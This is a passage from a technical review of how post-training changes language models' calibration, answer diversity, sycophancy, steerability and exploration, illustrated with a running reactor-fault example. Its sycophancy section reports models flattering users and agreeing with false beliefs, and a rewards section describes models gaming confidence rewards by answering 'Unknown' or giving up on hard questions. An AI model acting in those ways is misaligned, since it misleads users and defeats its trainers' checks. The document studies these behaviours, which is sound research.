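Their explanation is that training on text prediction rewards calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model gives its main answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could predict the text better by giving that answer less often, so training should correct the excess if the correction is easy to learn. SFT uses the same kind of objective, but RLHF and DPO use different ones that don't correct overconfidence.

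Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence that preference tuning itself can damage calibration, though it comes from versions of a single model.

In the same experiments, base models became *underconfident* on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a narrow plurality of their answers. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with an assistant that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of reasoning.

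Post-training does not always make a model less calibrated. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found lower ECE in the post-trained versions, across model sizes and on all three of its confidence measures. The post-trained models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The comparison covers all of post-training, so preference tuning could still have hurt calibration while another stage more than repaired it.

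The degree of overconfidence also differs between finished models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that exam answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

A base model can sometimes help correct much of a tuned model's overconfidence without retraining. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model to adjust a finished model's confidence, without an answer key. On medical questions, this reduced the ECE of a Llama model trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. With a base model from another company, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

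But a correction that makes the top answer's confidence accurate may not restore a suppressed rival. Temperature scaling, a standard method, flattens all the probabilities together. In the reactor example, taking square roots and rescaling exactly reverses the typicality bias, which had squared the original percentages. If training has instead penalized only the runaway, the same flattening gives 53% for the sensor, 28% for the pump, 18% for the reagent and 0.7% for the runaway. The percentages for the three ordinary causes are then badly wrong, and the runaway still has little more than a third of its original probability.

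### Overconfidence from verifiable rewards

RLVR can make a model more overconfident even though it uses no human preferences. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. On a 2024 mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each problem, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312, which was already severe, to 0.362.

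The researchers attribute this to the collapse expected in theory when training only maximizes reward. Their formal claim that *every* optimal model gives a single answer is too strong, since any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward. The experiment also started from a model that had already been post-trained, so the model's initial level of overconfidence is not evidence about RLVR.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied a case closer to scientific hypotheses, where the outcome is uncertain. They trained Qwen3-4B on results from a large CRISPR gene-editing experiment to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a chosen feature of a cell. The model gave a probability between 1% and 99%, and its reward was the log score for the observed outcome.

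The ECE on genes the model had not seen in training was 0.29 with ordinary GRPO and 0.04 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use for RLHF. Accuracy was 67% to 68% across all the methods, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

The trouble comes from how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. Suppose an effect occurs in 70% of experiments, and the group contains one forecast of 70% and one of 90%. Before scaling, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 higher than the other when the effect occurs and 1.10 lower when it doesn't. On average, the accurate 70% forecast scores 0.15 higher.

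Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size. The 90% forecast now gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, for an average of +0.4, so training reinforces the exaggeration. The bias grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

In a simpler simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every forecast to the nearest extreme. An outcome with a 30% chance got the lowest available forecast, 1%, which would make a worthwhile experiment look pointless. Removing the division fixed the problem in both the simulation and the gene task, where the ECE fell to 0.04.

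Bereket and Leskovec rewarded accurate probabilities, while RLHF rewards answers that judges like, so their results do not show that RLHF is safe when developers use PPO. Their experiment does show that even a reward for accurate probabilities can produce inaccurate ones if the algorithm distorts the reward.

### Probabilities for several explanations at once

Measuring how a model spreads belief over rival causes requires a test in which it assigns a probability to each one. Some researchers have built such tests from problems with a known correct posterior, meaning the probabilities a perfect Bayesian reasoner would reach. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) calculates this posterior over a set of possible hidden causes as evidence accumulates. It also defines two faulty reasoners for comparison. One never updates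 its original probabilities, and the other assigns all the probability to the candidate that most closely matches the evidence on the surface.

This comparison would be useful in the reactor example. A tuned model that resembled the first faulty reasoner would not change its credence in a runaway as the temperature climbed. A model that resembled the second would drop every cause except the one it currently favored, and might later have to reverse itself.

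*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) also compares models' probabilities with a known posterior. Its method groups phrases that express the same state, adds up their probabilities, and learns a correction from training scenarios before being tested on new ones. The error is a distance between two sets of probabilities, with zero for a perfect match. For GPT-4.1-mini, increasing the number of training scenarios from 30 to 240 reduced the error only slightly, from 0.045 to 0.039. The experiment does not show how preference tuning had changed the original probabilities.

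Listing rival answers can seem to improve a model's calibration. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked models 4,326 short factual questions, first with no options and then with the correct answer listed among three plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o's expected calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037. But its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and if the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average confidence hardly changed, from roughly 80% to 77%. The options seem to have improved calibration more by raising accuracy than by lowering confidence. An operator can't count on the same improvement, because nobody knows in advance that the true cause is on the list.

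Another approach weighs hypotheses outside the language model. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses a model to propose and revise several hypotheses, then calculates each one's posterior probability from how simply it can be described and how well it fits the data. An engineer could inspect those probabilities directly, as in King's robot scientist. Preference tuning could still worsen the hypotheses the model proposes.

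Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the probabilities that a base model and its preference-tuned version assign to the same list of rival explanations. Researchers could make one with the Olmo 3 checkpoints by giving each checkpoint the same possible causes, including "something else", and asking for probabilities after each new piece of evidence. The log score would show whether DPO had made low probabilities too low, and the changes between steps would show whether the model had also become slower to revise them.

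### When the unusual idea comes from the user

An operator may also be convinced of their own theory, for example that radio signals from a nearby mast are heating the reactor. If judges like answers that agree with the user, preference tuning could make the model too willing to accept this idea, the opposite of the effect critics of tuning fear. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user beyond what the evidence supports, is therefore a second way for tuning to distort credence.

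Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if they claimed to dislike it.

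Sycophancy can therefore suppress unusual hypotheses as well as promote them. If an operator writes "it's obviously the sensor", the model may agree and not mention a runaway. If another operator suspects the radio mast, the model may agree with that. In both cases, the model's credence follows the user's opinion when it should follow the evidence.

To see whether preference data could cause this, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train Anthropic's models. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and people also favored truthful answers. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

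The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates how much the reward model favors falsehoods, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

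Optimizing answers for this reward model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds decreased when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference tuning can't be its only source.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the direction varies. For a user with a false belief, sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Ideal RLHF changes the odds of agreement to

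$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over correcting answers}}.$$

Suppose the model agrees with the radio theory 20% of the time before tuning, and every agreeing answer earns a reward 0.1 higher than every correction. Judges would create that reward gap by favoring agreement only about 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, which raises agreement to 40%. If the model had agreed just 0.1% of the time, the same reward would raise agreement only to 0.27%. Tuning therefore shifts agreement most on ideas the model was already unsure about, which probably include many unusual but possible hypotheses.

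Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each factual question where the user was mistaken, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting answers by reward increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. A model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its SFT version, which links at least part of the increase to preference tuning.

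A larger study of human judgments makes the bias look weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded 41,783 examples from three datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The difference was only 1.5 percentage points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

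Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. But tuning can amplify a weak preference. In the first dataset, the more agreeable answer won in 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. If the answers differed in no other way, ideal tuning at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35. Real answers also differ in quality, which could strengthen or offset this effect.

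The same study found sources of sycophancy other than human preference data. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. An operator whose assistant remembers earlier conversations might therefore get more agreement with a pet theory, even if the model's training hasn't changed.

It is less clear whether training a model to be sycophantic also damages its calibration on ordinary questions. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (April 2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time, so the experiment did not show the calibration collapse that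 the paper's title describes.

The training may have been too weak to change the model's calibration. It lasted only 750 steps, and the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled conversations before training began. Sahoo calls the starting point a base model but also credits instruction tuning for its resistance, so the experiment doesn't compare calibration before and after a first round of post-training. The test questions also contained no user opinions, and a model could stay calibrated on such questions while becoming overconfident about whatever its users believe.

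The clearest case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Shapira and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI blames regressions in behavior on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. They also cite studies of sycophancy in conversations that reinforce users' delusions. These studies document the behavior but don't isolate how much preference tuning contributes to it. For a user with a delusion, a model that entertains unusual ideas too readily could do more harm than one that dismisses them.

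Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing answers by just enough to stop tuning from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The penalty applies only where the user is wrong, and people may not yet know whether an unusual hypothesis is wrong. If developers treated every odd-sounding theory as false, the correction would train the model to reject good ideas along with bad ones.

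### Rewarding honest probabilities

A more general fix is to reward a model for accurate confidence. Ma and colleagues had their model state its confidence after each answer, then trained the reasoning and the confidence on separate rewards. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this reduced Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy improved as much as it did under ordinary GRPO. Two methods that combined correctness and calibration in a single objective also improved calibration, but the resulting models were less accurate.

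Models can also exploit combined rewards. If the log score is the only reward, a model can answer "Unknown" with almost zero confidence. The answer is marked wrong, as the model predicted, so its score is nearly perfect. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem.

One possible reward subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), from the outcome itself. A correct answer therefore receives $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one receives $-c^2$. A model that has a chance $p$ of being right and reports $c=p$ receives $p^2$ on average. This is positive for any $p$ above zero and grows with $p$, so the model gets the most reward by answering as accurately as it can.

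If the Brier penalty counts double, the average reward becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model then does better by giving up on hard questions and reporting zero confidence. If the reward is a point for correctness plus the log score, giving up earns a higher average reward whenever $p$ is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B, using questions about supplied documents after randomly removing two of the documents. The table shows accuracy after training.

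| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Log score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The badly designed rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Discouraging guesses on hard questions hinders the search for unusual explanations, because a good but improbable hypothesis usually has well under a 50% chance of being right.

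Even the sound Brier reward wouldn't help the reactor operator much. An honest model would earn an average of 0.49 by naming the sensor at 70% confidence but only 0.0004 by naming the runaway at 2%, so it would learn to report its confidence in the sensor honestly but have no reason to mention the runaway. Developers could instead ask for probabilities over all the causes and base the reward on the log of the probability given to the true one. A model that lowered the runaway from 2% to almost zero would then score much worse whenever a runaway occurred. This would require many past faults with known causes. Tan and colleagues leave rewards for such probability distributions to future work.

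## Interventions: can prompts or different training bring the alternatives back?

Prompts can help show whether a tuned model has lost the ability to think of a runaway reaction or has only stopped suggesting one by default. A prompt that gets the model to suggest a runaway is stronger evidence than one that fails, because a different prompt might have worked. The prompt "What less obvious causes could there be?" tests whether the model can propose a runaway itself, whereas "Could this be a runaway?" supplies the hypothesis and tests only whether the model can evaluate it.

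### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, also designed a prompt to get around it, called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several answers, such as five, with a probability for each. A program can then pick one at random according to those probabilities, or the user can keep the whole set. To get more, the user asks for another five in the same conversation. The researchers kept the sets small because quality dropped when one reply contained too many answers.

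They reason that a heavily tuned model gives the most likely reply to whatever prompt it receives. It answers "name a cause" with the faulty sensor, but a prompt to "name five causes with their probabilities" makes it list other causes too. The operator would do better to read that list than to sample from it, because a runaway listed at 2% is visible to any reader but comes up in only about one of 50 random draws.

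In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models benefited more. Separate tests found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Users can also ask only for answers below a chosen probability, which would suit an operator who has already checked the sensor. A prompt could evidently recover most of the lost diversity, at least for poems, stories and jokes, but the researchers did not ask the models for rival explanations of evidence.

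The method may not need the probabilities to work. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the method with asking a model to list every answer it could think of. They tested each request both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before that message. The table shows coverage after 50 answers. Some questions had a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, and others were open-ended. For the open-ended questions, coverage means the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of the highest possible total.

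| Request | Llama 8B, fixed | GPT-4o, fixed | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers (user's message) | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| List all answers (system prompt) | 72.0% | 68.1% | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| The same, with probabilities | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The last row is closest to the original wording of verbalized sampling, and the plain list in the first row beat it in all four columns. Adding probabilities sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers in one reply. But coverage doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are accurate, which an operator would also need to know to decide which fault to check first.

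Long lists add variety but lower measured quality. When a randomly chosen model gave 50 answers one at a time, about 14 were distinct and their average quality was 4.9 out of 10. When it listed as many as it could in each reply, about 28 were distinct, but average quality fell to 3.7. Quality also declined from the start of a list to its end, and on one set of questions the answers were about two-thirds shorter. A runaway near the end of the list might therefore get only a few vague words, but the operator could then ask about each cause separately. Part of the decline in quality may be an artifact, because the scores came from a reward model, which could give an answer a lower score for being unfamiliar.

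Using different models for different questions also helped. None of the 18 open models that Liu and colleagues tested was best on every question. Picking the best one for each question would have raised coverage on a set of real user prompts from 23.8% to 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%. Dividing the 50 answers among more than two models brought no further improvement.

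### Describing alternatives without producing them

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) tests more directly whether knowledge of the alternatives survives. GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

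The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages, so always answering A gives an error of 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 with a plain request for one answer. Seven other prompts, including a warning about the model's bias and a step-by-step sampling procedure, never brought it below 0.43. When the model wrote a list of examples or a set of probabilities in one reply, the error was 0.03. The list worked as well as the probabilities, which fits the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

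Describing the spread of answers is easy in these tasks because the prompt already contains the percentages. The same paper includes a harder test, in which the model had to estimate how the public had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The usual method is to have the model play one respondent at a time and count the answers. Its average error was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model described the whole spread at once. Describing the spread was still more accurate than playing respondents on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were worst.

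By analogy, the operator might do better to ask "Out of 100 reactors with these readings, how many would have each fault?" than to ask repeatedly for the cause. The survey questions came with a fixed set of options, so although the result suggests that a tuned model can still weigh uncommon answers, it doesn't show that the model would think of them.

The researchers also measured the error in single answers after each training stage of an OLMo 2 model. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR, so DPO added about as much error as SFT. Error can also rise without preference tuning. A Mistral assistant whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model.

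Rewording the question restored some of the spread in answers. Shuffling the survey options and varying the phrasing from call to call reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. On open-ended survey tasks, paraphrasing alone raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. An operator may therefore get more causes by asking a question in five different ways than by repeating the same words five times, although rewording can't recover a cause that the model has entirely ruled out.

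### Why more randomness recovers so little

Raising the temperature barely improved coverage on *HypoSpace*. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to two problems with the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token, one with their shape and one with their order.

Suppose the next word decides which cause the model names, and the model gives the sensor 95%, the pump 4%, the reagent 0.85% and the runaway 0.1%. The remaining 0.05% is spread over 50,000 words that make no sense there, each with a probability of one in 100 million. Setting the temperature to 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The runaway rises to 0.5%, but the nonsense words together rise to 79% because there are so many of them. The problem is the shape of the distribution, which concentrates probability on a few good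 words and scatters the rest over a very long tail.

Developers often try to filter out nonsense by letting the model choose only among its most probable words. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that good and bad words are often mixed together further down the ranking, so a strict cutoff removes good alternatives and a loose one admits errors. The losses also compound over a long answer: if a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten choices, only about 11% of the good answers remain possible.

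The good alternatives are often still available to the model. For story writing and similar tasks, the researchers used a filter that restricted the first two generated words to ones already labeled as valid. The average distance in meaning between outputs was 0.40 with this filter, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no filter, although scores varied widely within each method. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, it ranked the valid words above all others, so only their probabilities were wrong. The filter requires knowing in advance which answers are valid, and the reactor operator doesn't know that. The researchers also leave open how much each training stage contributes to the two problems.

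### When instructions stop working

The prompts so far are general requests for variety. An operator could also give a specific instruction, such as "argue that this is a runaway reaction". A model's steerability is how well it takes up a view or approach when told to. If tuning reduces steerability, even a user who knows exactly what to ask for may not get it.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each side of a dimension. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each side of each dimension, giving twelve training runs per model. They used SFT on three models, RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

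The favored side soon dominated the models' default answers, including on topics left out of training. The models were good at choosing the other side when told to at first, but became worse at it with more training. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) made this decline larger in both RLHF and DPO.

A model that fails to follow such an instruction may be refusing, or it may be unable to tell which answer the instruction calls for. To distinguish these cases, the researchers showed the model a description of one side and asked which of the two answers expressed it. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed this test. Only a small share looked like refusals, where the model recognized the answer but didn't give it.

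Dierking and colleagues then took the most heavily trained Llama models, which scored near zero on both tests, and trained them only on recognition questions. After a few updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the default answers mostly stayed on the favored side. A narrow default and a loss of steerability can therefore be treated separately. The two kinds of question had similar wording, so some improvement may have carried over from one format to the other. The experiment doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

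"Unable to recognize" may also overstate the damage. A question counted as recognized only if the model matched the answers correctly for both sides, so a model that guessed would pass about a quarter of the time. We would expect a score near zero from a model that picks the favored answer whatever the question asks. That habit could hide knowledge the model still has, and the quick recovery fits this explanation. It also fits the finding that some models could still argue for the opposing option in their own words after they stopped choosing it, though they lost this ability too with further training.

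These experiments concern values, and the training was deliberately one-sided. Ordinary preference tuning mixes many goals and rarely pushes every answer in one direction, so applying the result to hypotheses is an inference. If the result does apply, a model trained on data that always favored sensor faults might eventually fail to argue for a runaway even when told to. A developer could check by showing the model two fault reports and asking which one describes a runaway.

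### Changing the training objective

Prompts help only users who know to use them, so several groups have tried to change the training itself. Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It keeps the model close to its starting point, and it preserves variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \lambda H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_0).$$

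Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's answers, and $H(\pi,\pi_0) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi_0(y)$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives answers that were likely before tuning. If λ equals β, the formula is the ordinary RLHF objective. Otherwise the best model is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi^*(y)^{\beta/\lambda},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ordinary optimum. Making λ twice β takes the square root of each tuned probability. For the four reactor causes, this has the same effect as temperature scaling, which can reverse typicality bias but only partly restores a runaway that judges have marked down.

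The two methods differ in real text. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities for every word, which makes nonsense more likely. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers, so a garbled answer stays much less likely than a sensible one. In tests on Mistral 7B, it gave a better balance of diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs of measures.

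Soft Preference Learning has a drawback when the user wants only one answer. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10%, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Calibration on multiple-choice questions also improved, to better than before preference tuning, while accuracy stayed similar. Setting λ too high lowered quality.

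Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target for how often each view should appear. Their objective keeps the KL penalty and adds a second penalty for moving away from the target. If the two penalties have equal weight, the best probability for each view is proportional to the geometric mean of its ordinary tuned probability and its target. With a target of 2%, the marked-down runaway would rise from 0.014% to about 0.17%, and a target penalty ten times as strong as the KL penalty would bring it to 1.3%. In early tests, the method moved a Llama model's answers on one value dimension closer to the target while training rewarded one side of a different dimension. The method gives up some reward wherever the target calls for less popular answers, and someone has to choose the target.

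### Rewarding several good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues explain why equal rewards never help a rare good answer catch up with a common one, and they propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). MARA identifies the good answers and gives the rare ones just enough extra reward to make them as likely as a common one. In the reactor example, the best model under these rewards would name each of the four causes 25% of the time. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

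An even spread is useful for proposing hypotheses, since ten answers would almost certainly include a runaway. It would mislead anyone who read the frequencies as probabilities, because a fault that occurs 2% of the time would appear in a quarter of the answers. The method also works only if a person or reward model counts the runaway as a good answer.

The mode-conditioned training in *Forty Shades of Blue* widened Qwen3-8B's range of hypotheses on HypoBench. The model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and the further an answer's meaning is from the nearest of the other five, the larger its variety reward. An answer gets that reward only if its quality passes a threshold, which the researchers set for each prompt by scoring five answers from the original model. The table adds the HypoBench results for two other models and for Qwen3-8B when it reasons before answering, with variety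 measured as the effective number of distinct hypotheses and quality as the benchmark's own rating.

| Model | Variety before | Variety after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct answers | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 2.1 | 8.1 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.60 | 3.65 |
| GLM-4 9B | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.75 | 3.68 |

These are large gains in variety for small changes in quality. Quality fell more on NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers to open-ended prompts, where the score of the Qwen model that reasons first dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 84% when it answered without a role, though its average over seven general benchmarks rose slightly. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports that numbered roles without the training gave much less variety, so the prompt alone doesn't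 explain the result. The training would still not reward an unusual hypothesis for being different if the reward model scored it below the threshold.

The same experiments included DivPO, a form of DPO that trains a model to prefer rare, good answers to common, poor ones. On HypoBench, it raised the direct-answer Qwen model's variety from 1.9 to 2.3 and lowered quality from 4.03 to 3.89. This modest gain in variety shows that preference tuning can widen the range of hypotheses when developers choose the preference pairs for that purpose.

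### Keeping the base model's range of topics

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes a method that begins earlier, while the base model is still learning to predict text. Developers put a short note before each document listing its topic, field, main action and the people or things it mentions, and the model learns to write both the notes and the documents. During SFT, the model learns to answer based on a note, but the developers turn off the part of the training signal that would change how it writes notes. In use, the model first writes a note and then an answer that matches it. In the reactor example, the note might name a type of fault, and the model would choose that fault from the broad range found in the original training text.

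Models trained this way lost about one-sixth as much diversity as models with ordinary SFT. On story writing, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap to its base model. The researchers report that quality matched that of ordinary post-training. Asking ordinary assistants to brainstorm first, or to write several stories in one conversation, raised diversity, but not to the base model's level.

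The main drawback of annotation-based training is that developers have to annotate the original training data and can't add the method to a finished model. The method addresses the loss of range caused by SFT, but the experiments did not test whether the wider range would remain after preference tuning. If judges preferred answers about sensors, preference tuning could still teach the model to write notes about sensors.

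## Training runs: does earlier tuning limit exploration in later reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces. If an earlier training stage has made a correct but unusual answer very rare, a later stage may never reinforce it.

Suppose a developer uses GRPO to train a model on past reactor faults with known causes, with 16 attempts per case. In one case, the cause was a runaway reaction. If the model names the runaway in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of the 16 is correct is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. At 0.05%, the chance is 0.8%. When all 16 attempts are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the case.

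A single correct answer can make later ones much more likely. With GRPO's scaling of rewards, one correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each wrong answer gets −0.26. A low starting probability therefore mainly delays learning rather than preventing it. On average, the first correct answer takes 100 attempts at a 1% success rate and 2,000 at 0.05%, and a developer with a fixed budget may stop before then.

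### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers usually measure exploration with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 5%. Its average pass@1 is 32.5% and its average pass@64 is 98%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 100% and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 50%, but average pass@64 falls to 50%.

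During training, developers often watch the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as an early sign of such narrowing. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out what makes it fall. If training raises the raw score of a token with probability $p$ by a small amount ε, the entropy $H$ changes by approximately

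$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, p\,(H + \ln p).$$

Entropy therefore falls when the rewarded token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and rises when it is below. If each reactor cause were a single token, the threshold would be $e^{-0.85}$, or 43%. Rewarding the sensor answer, at 70%, would narrow the model's answers, and rewarding any of the other three would widen them. Models mostly sample likely tokens, so most of their correct answers consist of likely tokens, and rewarding those answers tends to reduce entropy.

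Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that during SFT on worked solutions, pass@1 rose steadily while pass@k fell quickly. Averaging the weights of a late checkpoint with those of an early one restored almost all the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. Reinforcement learning on the averaged model then gave better results with less data.

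Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar split for RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The RLVR-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given many. The researchers concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce. Their mathematics experiments applied RLVR directly to base models, so preference tuning can't explain why the trained models fell behind in those experiments.

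One objection is that a model can succeed at large $k$ by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to hard problems among the base models' attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, the RLVR-trained model stayed ahead of the base model even at large $k$.

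Multiple-choice tests are an even worse measure of exploration. In one experiment in *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), GRPO raised an 8B model's pass@1 on the science test GPQA from 48% to 53% and lowered its pass@16 from 89% to 84%. The drop may reflect less guessing rather than less exploration, because each question has four options and random guessing would score 99% on pass@16.

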